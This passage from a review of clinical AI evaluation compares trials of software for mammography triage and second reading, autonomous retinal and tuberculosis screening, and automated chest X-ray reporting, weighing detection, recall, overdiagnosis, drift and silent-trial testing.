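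This design avoids most of the false marks of the older systems. In the software group, radiologists saw alerts on 2,233 of 260,739 examinations and accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers radiologists would otherwise have missed, though the other radiologist reading the same examination might have caught some of them.

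The study covered 463,094 women and found a detection rate 17.6% higher with the software, but it was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the viewing program that contained the software, and they could see the "normal" label before they chose. Some read the labelled examinations in that program and then went back to their usual one for the rest. They did this because, for much of the study, the new program couldn't zoom all four images at once, and because notes made in one program did not display properly in the other when colleagues met to discuss a case.

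Easy cases therefore ended up in the software group and cancers in the comparison group, which made the software look worse than it was. Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan to correct for this. They estimated the probability that someone would use the software on each examination, given the pair of readers and the label. They then gave the most weight to examinations where using the software and not using it were about equally likely.

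| Result | Software, raw | No software, raw | Software, corrected | No software, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The raw gain in detection is about 8%, so more than half of the 17.6% comes from the correction. The correction also reverses the result for recall, which was about 16% higher with the software before the correction and slightly lower after it.

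The correction is reasonable and passed several checks. In one, the researchers compared groups that should not have differed and estimated a difference of only 0.8%, with a confidence interval of roughly 10% either way. But weights based on the label and the readers can't account for everything a radiologist might notice in an image before switching programs. PRAIM is good evidence that such an aid can work across 12 sites and 119 radiologists without lowering detection, but much weaker evidence that the gain is 17.6%. Its results on interval cancers are still to come.

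### Leaving low-risk examinations unread

Triage saves more work if nobody reads the low-risk examinations. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this approach, AITIC, in Córdoba, Spain, which used the same version of Transpara as MASAI.

The trial was paired. Each of the 31,301 women had her examination assessed under both strategies, so differences between women can't explain the result. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read each examination without software. Under the other, examinations that the software scored from 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

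The software strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but it also recalled more women. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that recall rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The non-inferiority margin was a relative increase of 5%, so the strategy failed the non-inferiority test for recall. Because the whole interval lies above that margin, the failure reflects a real increase in recall rather than a trial too small to give a clear result.

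It is less clear whether this is a bad result. The positive predictive value stayed at about 13%, so the additional recalls found cancer about as often as ordinary ones, with about seven recalls for each additional cancer. A programme that accepts that rate for its existing recalls has little reason to reject it for the new ones, unless its clinics cannot see the extra women.

These totals also combine different results for two types of imaging. About 14,000 women had tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles and builds them into thin slices. For these women, the software strategy saved work but left detection and recall about the same. Among women who had ordinary digital mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points. A service that uses only tomosynthesis should expect to save labour but not to find more cancers.

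Standard reading found cancer in 11 of the 19,917 examinations that the software classed as low risk. That is about one in 1,800 unread examinations, or 5.6% of the 198 cancers that standard reading detected. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares these 11 misses with 54 cancers that radiologists missed without the software. The software strategy also missed 13 cancers in examinations that radiologists did read, so the fair comparison is 24 against 54.

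In other data, the share of cancers in the unread group was lower. In PRAIM's comparison group, examinations labeled "normal" contained 25 of 1,202 detected cancers, or 2.1%. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of past tomosynthesis examinations in which triage would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. The thresholds, programs and women all differ, so none of these percentages applies to triage in general.

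None of them includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, either. Those appear later as interval cancers, which cannot be attributed to either strategy in AITIC because every woman received both. So the trial shows that the software strategy finds more cancers at screening, but not whether women whose examinations nobody reads will have more interval cancers. ScreenPoint Medical states that this use is outside Transpara's American clearance and European certificate.

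### Software as another reader

Software can also replace one of the two human readers. Kelly and colleagues tested Google's program for this role on 115,973 old British examinations, using the reference standard described in the first section. The program's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was 94.3%, compared with the reader's 95.2%, a difference within the study's 5% non-inferiority margin. However, the program would have recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the first reader.

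The program did best at first screens, where it flagged 7.1% of women, compared with 11.8% for the human reader, and detection was at least as good. This may be because human readers use earlier images to recognise what is normal for each woman, and a first screen has none. At later screens, the program had a higher recall rate than the human reader.

Studies on old images can overstate or understate the program's accuracy. The program flagged 25.0% of the women who later had an interval cancer, but it located the lesion in only 58.1% of those cases. A flag elsewhere in the breast might not have led to a diagnosis, so the share it would have caught early could be nearer 15%. Conversely, if the program flags a woman whom both human readers cleared and no cancer appears during follow-up, the flag counts as a false alarm, although further tests at the time might have found a cancer.

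When Kelly and colleagues simulated the program as second reader, detection rose by about 18% and human readings before arbitration fell by 46.4%. Arbitration readings rose by 60.3%, because software and humans disagree more often than two humans do. Total reading time still fell by 32%. The shift toward arbitration matters for staffing because some British services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration. A simulation has to assume what arbitrators would decide. Warren, Venton and colleagues studied arbitration separately in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026). A later test of the program on live cases showed that its threshold needed adjusting.

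Better evidence for this role comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with the same paired design as AITIC. It included 55,581 women, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 publications on how to combine software with double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. Recalls fell by 4%. The gain is small, but radiologists do one fewer reading per woman, and results are not noticeably worse.

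A more cautious option is to keep both human readers and add the software afterwards. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study in Aberdeen that did this. Two humans read the examinations of 10,889 women as usual and found 106 cancers. The software's result appeared only after they had finished, and only if it recommended recall for a woman whom the humans had cleared. This happened 1,345 times. Further human review led to 55 recalls and the detection of 11 more cancers, seven of them invasive.

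The extra read found cancer in 11 women, or one cancer for every 122 flags. Arbitrators had already cleared four of these women. Most of the reviews took under 30 seconds, usually because earlier images showed that the suspicious area had not changed, and total reading work rose by 6%. The human readers could not rely on the software in their first reading because they had not yet seen its result. This kind of extra read can add recalls but not remove them, so it raises the recall rate, in this case by 11.3%.

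GEMINI also simulated 16 other arrangements. In the main one, the software replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman was clear, and the extra read stayed in place. This would still have found the 11 additional cancers and kept the usual recall rate, while cutting human readings by 31% with one arbitrator or 19% with three. The 11 cancers were found in live use, but the savings are calculated on the assumption that readers would behave the same if they knew the software was replacing the second reader.

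Any service that replaces a human reader with software needs to keep some readers in reserve. Hernström and colleagues report that software failures affected 342 of about 53,000 examinations in MASAI. In Aberdeen, the software's own exclusion rules ruled out about one examination in ten, and an old programming error in the hospital's system had already kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the software. All these women had ordinary double reading, and a rota that assumed a 44% reduction in reading would have left nobody to do it.

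### Overdiagnosis

All the live studies above found more cancers with software, but finding a cancer does not always help the woman. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms in her lifetime, and finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. It is not a false alarm, because the biopsy correctly shows cancer. But the woman then has surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy, for a disease that would not have harmed her. Doctors cannot tell which patients are overdiagnosed, so researchers have to look for signs of overdiagnosis in whole groups.

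One sign is the type of cancer found. In situ cancers are still confined to the milk ducts, and some never spread, particularly those of low grade, whose cells look closest to normal. In PRAIM's corrected figures, in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. About 60% of the additional cancers were therefore in situ. AITIC found 35% more in situ cancers and 10.1% more invasive ones. MASAI is more reassuring. Of its 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 in situ, and in situ cancers of the lowest grade did not increase.

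A 2026 expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, argues that MASAI's additional cancers suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Small size and lack of spread are weaker evidence than they seem, because harmless cancers share these features with dangerous ones caught early. Grade and subtype are more informative, and 21 of the additional invasive cancers belonged to subtypes that tend to grow faster.

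Later diagnoses are a better test of whether software finds dangerous cancers earlier, because if it does, fewer should appear after screening. In MASAI, the software group had 76 more cancers than the comparison group at screening, but only 11 fewer in the following two years. Over the whole period, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the software group and 355 in the comparison group. If the software only brought diagnoses forward, most of this difference of 65 should disappear at the comparison group's next screens. Any excess that persists for many years is probably overdiagnosis.

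The rise in sensitivity does not settle this, because overdiagnosed cancers count as successes. Suppose the software group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the comparison group, so that its 76 additional detections prevented none. Its sensitivity would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%, compared with 73.8% in the comparison group. The number of interval cancers is the safer measure, because detecting harmless cancers does not reduce it.

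Some of the additional cancers are very likely overdiagnosed, since ordinary screening already produces some overdiagnosis. The proportion is unknown, but the high-grade in situ cancers and faster-growing invasive cancers in MASAI are a good reason to think that most are not overdiagnosed.

### Countries with one reader

Nearly all of this evidence comes from countries where two people read every mammogram. MASAI reduced reading workload by 44% by removing second readings. Its software group still needed 1.15 readings per woman, including those at consensus meetings. In an American clinic where one person reads each mammogram, the same procedure would therefore add work. To reduce its workload, the clinic would have to leave some mammograms to the software alone, and that role has the least evidence on safety.

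The effect on detection may also not carry over, and it could differ in either direction. A single reader misses cancers that a second would catch, about 0.44 per 1,000 in a meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite, so software has more to find. But single reading usually has no arbitration to stop the false alarms the software causes. American readers also have a much lower threshold for recalling women. Specificity was about 90% in Fenton and colleagues' study, compared with 98.5% in MASAI, so a reader who recalls one healthy woman in ten may respond to a mark quite differently from a Swedish reader who recalls one or two in a hundred.

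Direct evidence is scarcer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's single-reader programme. The cancer detection rate was 5.70 per 1,000 with a software aid and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recall. This result is encouraging and contradicts the older American studies. But AI-STREAM was not a randomised trial, and the older systems also looked good until researchers measured them in routine use. The same review combines AI-STREAM with MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD into a single average but advises against using it, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

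### Which role to choose

The table compares each role with double reading by humans alone. Detection and recall rates cannot be compared between rows because the countries screen different women at different intervals.

| Role of the software | Source and design | Cancers per 1,000, with and without | Recall rate, with and without | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage plus aid | Hernström and colleagues: randomised | 6.4 and 5.0 | 2.1% and 1.9% | 44% fewer |
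| Optional aid | Eisemann and colleagues: observational, corrected | 6.7 and 5.7 | 3.7% and 3.8% | Not reduced by design |
| Low-risk examinations unread, aid for the rest | Elías-Cabot and colleagues: paired | 7.3 and 6.3 | 5.5% and 4.8% | 64% fewer |
| Replacement for one reader | ScreenTrustCAD: paired | 4% more | 4% fewer | One fewer per woman, before arbitration |
| Extra read after two humans | de Vries and colleagues: live use, one service | 10.7 and 9.7 | 5.0% and 4.5% | 6% more |

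The case for adopting MASAI's combination is strongest for a double-reading service that is short of radiologists. It is the only option here with randomised evidence on interval cancers, and the service should copy the whole procedure, including the delayed marks. For a service that has enough staff and wants to miss fewer cancers, the extra read is the easiest option to introduce and to withdraw, because ordinary reading continues unchanged. Leaving examinations unread saves the most work, but its effect on interval cancers is still unknown.

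Britain is preparing a trial more than six times the size of MASAI. The government announced the trial, EDITH, in February 2025, with £11 million in funding and a plan to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. It is meant to establish whether one specialist with software can safely do the work that two do now. If it divides women evenly between two groups and finds a rate of interval cancers similar to MASAI's, it could estimate the difference between the groups to within about 12%, compared with about 30% in MASAI. Britain counts interval cancers over 40 months, so that estimate will come more than three years after the last woman takes part.

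## Letting software report without a human reader

In the AITIC trial, no human read the mammograms that software gave low scores. Eye clinics and tuberculosis programmes already let software report without a human reader in routine care, and some radiologists want to do the same with normal chest X-rays.

### Photographs of the retina

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, and treatment works best early. Yet Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. They tested IDx-DR, which became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that American regulators authorised in any field of medicine.

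The system is meant for ordinary primary care offices. A member of staff takes four photographs of the patient's retinas, and one program checks within seconds whether they are sharp, well exposed and show the right area. If not, the operator retakes them, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. A second program then looks for typical signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It combines these findings into a single result, positive or negative for more than mild disease. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity* reports a randomised trial of the same system. Under the trial's protocol, an eye specialist manages patients with a positive result and the rest repeat the test in 12 months, so only the negative results go unchecked.

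Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, where existing staff photographed their retinas after four hours of training. For the reference standard, expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs and scans of the retina, and a specialist reading centre graded them. The system found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. Sensitivity was above the 85% goal, but its confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the goal. At least one author was affiliated with IDx, the manufacturer.

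The system, whose results nobody checks, missed one in eight cases, but these were mostly the milder ones. It found 37 of the 38 people whose retinopathy threatened their sight. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only between 33% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale.

Those results leave out 33 people whose photographs the system rejected as too poor to judge. Ten of them had more than mild disease, so a service can't treat a rejected photograph as a negative result. If it refers all 33, sensitivity rises slightly, to 88%, and specificity falls to 86%. A negative result applies only to diabetic eye disease. The system was not designed to detect an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and it flagged five of the eleven people in the trial who had one.

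### Retinal software in routine use

Later evidence on how well software detects severe disease in routine use is mostly good. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a Google system that had screened more than 600,000 people. Specialists graded a random sample of about 400 images each quarter without relying on the software's result, and the final analysis included 4,537 images. Among images clear enough to judge, sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. The software graded all four missed cases as moderate, which still meant a referral. However, the sample excluded images on which the three graders could not agree, which probably removed some of the hardest ones, and several authors worked for Google.

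The bigger problem was image quality. The software rejected 947 images, which was 20.9% of the total and 32.5% of those from people over 60. It found moderate or worse retinopathy in 674, so poor images could put more pressure on eye clinics than the disease does.

It is worse for software to accept images it should reject. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a trial of a different product on 343 people in Indian public clinics. Human graders judged 50 eyes impossible to grade, 21 of them with cataracts, but the software recognised only about 8% of the 50 as unreadable. It also detected only 26.5% of eyes with macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can threaten sight.

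The largest comparison of products is *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, a London study in which Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on the photographs from 202,886 screening visits. They tested the systems for triage, in which humans would read only the positive results. The table shows five of the eight. Its last column, calculated from the published figures, covers roughly 5,600 visits whose photographs human graders had found unreadable.

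| Product | Sensitivity for disease needing referral | False alarms | Visits left for a human | Unreadable visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% | about 84% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% | about 97% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% | about 55% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% | about 52% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% | about 37% |

MONA would save the most work, but it would have cleared well over half of the visits that humans could not grade. The software may have been able to read some of those photographs. But a patient with a cataract that hides the retina needs an examination with other equipment, and a clear result would cancel that examination. EyeArt looks like the better choice for a service that can still have people read half its visits.

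All eight products found at least 95% of cases of the most advanced retinopathy, and most of what they missed was mild retinopathy with signs of damage near the centre of the retina. Among 18,887 visits by people with good eyesight who needed a referral, each product missed between five and 24 urgent cases. The reference standard was the programme's own final grade, which favours the human graders because senior staff re-read only a tenth of the examinations the first grader had called clear.

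A ranking from London may not hold elsewhere. *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (International Centre for Eye Health, 2026) reports a comparison of four products on 689 people in Tanzania. Remidio had the highest sensitivity there, 93.7%, and OphtAI the lowest, 83.9%, the reverse of their order in London. Versions and thresholds may have differed, but a buyer who relied on either study alone could pick the wrong product for their own clinic. Several developers declined to take part or did not reply, and in London only eight of the 25 invited agreed. Such comparisons may therefore make the market as a whole look better than it is.

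Newer systems are easier for staff to operate. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of AEYE-DS, which needs one photograph per eye. Beginners could get a usable result for more than 99% of patients, and sensitivity was 92–93%. Most of the paper's authors work for the manufacturer. The first trial's interval for sensitivity, 83% to 97%, also overlaps with that of IDx-DR.

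Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say that the first two autonomous systems handle under 0.1% of American eye screenings. They attribute this to slow photography and the need for eye drops. Brant and colleagues found only 3,440 uses of the relevant billing code between 2019 and 2023 in a database covering 107 million patients. Authorisation and payment were evidently not enough to make clinics use the systems widely.

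### Tuberculosis screening

Tuberculosis killed an estimated 1.23 million people in 2024, according to *Bridging the analog divide*. Over 80% of people with the disease do not report a cough lasting more than two weeks, the most common reason for referral, and over 60% report no cough at all. A chest X-ray can reveal the disease in many of them, but the countries with the most tuberculosis have few radiologists.

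Software can fill this gap by scoring each X-ray for signs of tuberculosis. People who score above the threshold give a sample of sputum, the mucus they cough up, for a laboratory test. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends such software for people aged 15 and over. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* describes the recommendation as conditional, with evidence of low to moderate certainty. The recommendation does not cover younger children, whose disease often looks different on an X-ray and is harder to detect.

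*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* names three products, CAD4TB, INSIGHT CXR and qXR, that WHO guidelines recommend in place of human readers. The software replaces the person who reads the X-ray, but a definite diagnosis still requires a molecular test or a culture, according to *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*.

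Whether the software improves care depends on the alternative. A program that misses more tuberculosis than a radiologist would makes care worse in a hospital with a radiologist on duty. In a district without one, the alternative may be to ask people whether they have a cough, which misses most of those with the disease. A program somewhat less accurate than a radiologist could still find far more cases there. Min, Halton and colleagues (2025), in *Scanned*, accordingly describe the software as a help where expert readers are scarce.

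*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, from a project in Manila, cites studies in which software performed about as well as human readers. But sensitivity is hard to measure, because people with low scores usually get no laboratory test. Suppose software flags 100 of 1,000 people and the laboratory confirms tuberculosis in 20 of them. If one of the 900 unflagged people has the disease, sensitivity is 95%, and if five do, it is 80%. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* reduced this problem in Uganda by requesting sputum from everyone who scored above 0.1 out of 1. Its estimates still depend on assumptions about the people below that score.

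### Chest X-rays reported as normal

A tuberculosis program looks for one disease, but clearing a hospital chest X-ray means ruling out every important disease among the dozens it can show. Automating this would save a lot of work. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the United Kingdom have waited more than 30 days for a report. They propose that software report the normal chest X-rays and radiologists report the rest. Clinicians could still request a radiologist's opinion on any of them. British law does not yet allow software to report X-rays in this way.

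In a rule-out design, the software scores each X-ray for any sign of abnormality, and the hospital sets the threshold so low that even slightly suspicious images go to a radiologist. Only images below the threshold get an automatic normal report. Sensitivity therefore measures how safe the design is, while specificity measures how much work it saves.

Nash and colleagues cite studies in which sensitivity was above 99% but specificity was only 28% to 67%. A threshold low enough to catch almost every abnormality also flags many normal X-rays, because a healed scar or an awkward posture can score as high as a small tumour. Between a third and nearly three quarters of the normal X-rays would therefore still need a radiologist, and the software's flag might make the radiologist more suspicious of them.

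The lowest of those specificities comes from a 2023 Danish study of 1,529 hospital patients, led by the radiologist Louis Plesner. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* gives the results for Oxipit's ChestLink software. It flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and correctly cleared 120 of 429 normal ones, or 7.8% of all X-rays in the study. The software would have issued 130 normal reports, and ten of them, or one in 13, would have been wrong. That share is high despite the software's sensitivity because most patients in the study had abnormal X-rays.

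The comparison with radiologists, whose reports had a sensitivity of 72.3%, means little. The researchers pointed out that radiologists also have to limit false alarms, and could probably match the software's sensitivity by flagging almost everything. About two thirds of the radiologists' apparent misses were minor findings that Danish hospitals do not routinely report.

Whether those minor findings count as abnormal depends on the definition of "normal". One definition that Nash and colleagues quote excludes every abnormality, including long-standing changes and harmless variations in anatomy. A looser one, "unremarkable", allows a set list of minor findings. An X-ray that is unremarkable in an 80-year-old with chronic lung disease may be alarming in a healthy student, and after surgery the reader has to know which changes to expect. Because no definition is agreed, two products with the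 same published sensitivity may have been tested against different ones.

RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes a second study by Plesner's group, of 1,961 patients, which used the looser definition. With sensitivity at 98% or higher, another product could correctly clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays. The upper figure was about a fifth of all X-rays. Under the reference standard, 37% of the X-rays were unremarkable, while 28% were normal in the first study. The change of definition probably explains part of the increase in the share cleared, but the patients and software also differed.

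The researchers also set the software to miss as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists had. A radiologist then graded how serious each miss was, without knowing whether the software or a radiologist had made it. The software's misses were more serious on average. Plesner thinks this is because radiologists know why the patient came in, and the software lacks that information. If so, software that clears patients on its own has to be more sensitive than the radiologists it replaces to do no more harm.

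Both Danish studies used old images, and there are still few prospective studies. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) found only two among 11 studies, one from Moscow and one from Singapore. The last two columns below are calculated from the review's counts, most of which its authors had to reconstruct from published accuracy figures.

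| Setting | X-rays | Sensitivity | Share cleared | Abnormal among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 99.1% | 8.5% | 1 in 13 |
| Singapore hospital, prospective | 20,944 | 97.6% | 28.6% | 1 in 20 |
| Korean health checks | 5,887 | 97.2% | 42.9% | 1 in 140 |
| Moscow preventive checks, prospective | 575,549 | 99.9% | 54.8% | 1 in 1,090 |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 96.2% | 71.5% | 1 in 1,250 |
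| Indian general population | 1,012,851 | 66.7% | 99.8% | 1 in 1,000 |

The reliability of a clear result depends more on how common illness is among the people being X-rayed than on the software's sensitivity. The program in the visa centres was less sensitive than the one in Denmark, but its clear results were far more reliable because few applicants were ill. Clear results can be reliable even when the software misses many abnormalities. In the Indian row, only one clear result in 1,000 was wrong, but the software had missed a third of the people with an abnormality.

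Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use, which is too confident. Their pooled specificity is 94.8%, with a confidence interval from 53.0% to 99.7%. Their strongest study, from Moscow and also led by Vasilev, lists no false alarms and counts 45% of people as abnormal, although the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. The study may have counted as abnormal every X-ray that the software did not clear. Its perfect specificity is not informative, although the 290 misses may still be.

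An accurate reading of an X-ray is also not always enough to decide what a patient needs. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads the request can recommend one, while an automatic report might reassure the doctor. Removing the easy cases would also leave radiologists with a harder list and trainees with fewer chances to learn what normal looks like. Nash and colleagues suggest mixing some normal X-rays back in, which would reduce the saving.

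### The argument over full automation

At the December 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, two radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania debated whether software should read chest X-rays on its own. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Saurabh Jha compared the chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, a data point that no pathologist checks by hand. For X-rays taken at the bedside, he wanted software to report only where the tubes and lines are, whether the lungs contain more or less air than before, and whether air has leaked around them. According to Klenske in the meeting's daily bulletin, Jha also argued that checking every result would defeat the purpose of automation.

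Warren Gefter replied that current software is not accurate or reliable enough to read every chest X-ray. He mentioned draft reports that described a hip replacement on a chest X-ray or referred to earlier images that did not exist. His main practical objection was drift, a change in patients, equipment or practice that alters how the software performs. Autonomous reading would need continuous drift detection with reliable alerts, which he said no existing method provides. He accepted narrower uses, including identifying normal X-rays and screening for tuberculosis where readers are scarce.

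Jha is right that no principle of medicine requires a human to read every image, as autoverification shows. But his analogy leaves out the control samples and delta checks that make laboratory results safer to release without human review. A hospital could run stored X-rays through its software every morning to check that the program had not changed, but this would not reveal that a new X-ray machine had made patients' images look different.

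Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays, which partly answers Gefter. But this is a slow way to find errors. If one clear result in 1,000 is wrong, radiologists would have to read about 1,000 of them to find one error, on average. Gefter's argument against full automation is therefore the stronger one today. However, Jha's three bedside questions are limited in scope, unlike the open-ended task of reading a chest X-ray, and they deserve their own trial.

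### Software that writes the whole report

Some newer programs write a complete report in ordinary sentences. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) summarises an evaluation in which seven chest radiologists judged reports on X-rays from 1,539 people. With minor corrections allowed, they found 88.4% of the software's reports and 89.2% of radiologists' reports acceptable. Without corrections, the figures were 66.8% and 75.7%.

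The stricter figures apply to autonomous use, since nobody would be there to correct the reports. By that standard, a third of the software's reports would reach the patient's doctor with something a radiologist wanted to change, compared with a quarter of the human reports. The software found more of the abnormalities that needed a referral (81.2% against 59.4%) but raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 81.0% against 93.6%. Most of the radiologists surveyed did not think it was reliable enough to replace them.

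*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study in which readers accepted 70.5% of the software's chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of the radiologists'. The gap was wider for an earlier program. In *CXR-LLaVA*, radiologists judged 22% of the software's reports unacceptable, and 12% of the original human ones.

All these studies test whether a radiologist would accept the wording, which is a weaker standard than whether the patient turned out to have the disease. A fluent report can also contain invented details, which a program that can only answer "normal" or "refer" cannot produce. Eun Kyoung Hong, the Stanford radiologist who judged the debate between Jha and Gefter, told the audience that up to 20% of the reports from one specialised model contained unsupported statements.

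### What the accepted uses share

In both retinal and tuberculosis screening, a positive result leads to a specialist or a laboratory test, so a false alarm takes time and causes worry but does not start treatment. Only a negative result from the software stands without a further check. Both kinds of screening also address a narrow question and serve people who might otherwise wait a long time for a human reader or never have one.

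Eye screening has a further safeguard because it is repeated. Someone whose early retinopathy is missed should have another photograph within a year or two, usually before losing any sight. This only works if the person comes back and the software sends unreadable photographs to a human instead of clearing them. A service that relies on repeat screening therefore has to track missed appointments as carefully as it tracks the software.

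Hospital patients often have a chest X-ray because of a symptom. If software wrongly reports the X-ray as normal, doctors may stop looking for the cause, and there is usually no later X-ray booked that might catch the mistake. Routine health checks are a safer place to start using software alone, because few of the people are ill and many will be X-rayed again. Even there, the hospital should first agree on a written definition of "normal" and set aside time for radiologists to re-read a sample of the images the software cleared.

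## Testing a system on site before its results count

Software that does well on stored images can fail on new patients. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a program that a Toronto children's hospital built to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect program and 0.5 for a coin toss. The kidney program's AUROC was 0.90 on stored images but 0.50 on new patients, where it flagged every kidney.

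The main cause was a difference in file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and saving the new images as JPEGs first raised the score to about 0.85. The team had first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data, but adjusting for age and for the side of the kidney barely helped. The fault harmed no patients because the clinicians never saw the program's predictions.

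### From stored cases to a randomised trial

The easiest test is to run the software on examinations the hospital already has. The hospital often knows how these cases turned out, so it can check whether the software would have classified them correctly. Kelly and colleagues sampled 25,000 women from each of five services and replaced anyone whose images had been used to train or test the program. They also replaced most women who had no later screen, because nobody could confirm they were healthy, and they acknowledge that this may have removed some underserved women. A test on stored cases can't show whether today's images resemble the old ones, or even whether they reach the software. On live cases about eight years later, the same program would at first have recalled two to three times as many women as the first human reader.

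A reader study tests whether the software makes people more accurate. Readers judge the same cases with and without it, usually some weeks apart (six in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues) so that they forget the images. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a program that grades how well the right side of the heart pumps. With its help, cardiologists' accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.6% and medical students' from 43.5% to 64.0%. A hospital with experienced readers should probably expect the smaller gain. But readers in a study know that no patient depends on their answers, so the study can't show how they would behave with a full list of real patients.

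In a silent trial, which some hospitals call shadow mode, the software runs on live cases but clinicians don't see its results. The trial tests whether the software works with this hospital's patients, machines and networks. Some of the problems it uncovers are unrelated to accuracy. When Kelly and colleagues prepared their silent trial, the national screening system couldn't take in the program's results automatically. It also required a reason for each recall, which the program didn't give. Eight of the nine services they interviewed still moved cases along on paper.

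Clinicians never see the output in a silent trial, so the trial cannot show how they will react to it. They might trust it too much, ignore it or read more slowly. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* argues that an evaluation can predict success in practice only if people have to respond to the tool, and by that standard a silent trial is still a bench test, even though it uses live cases.

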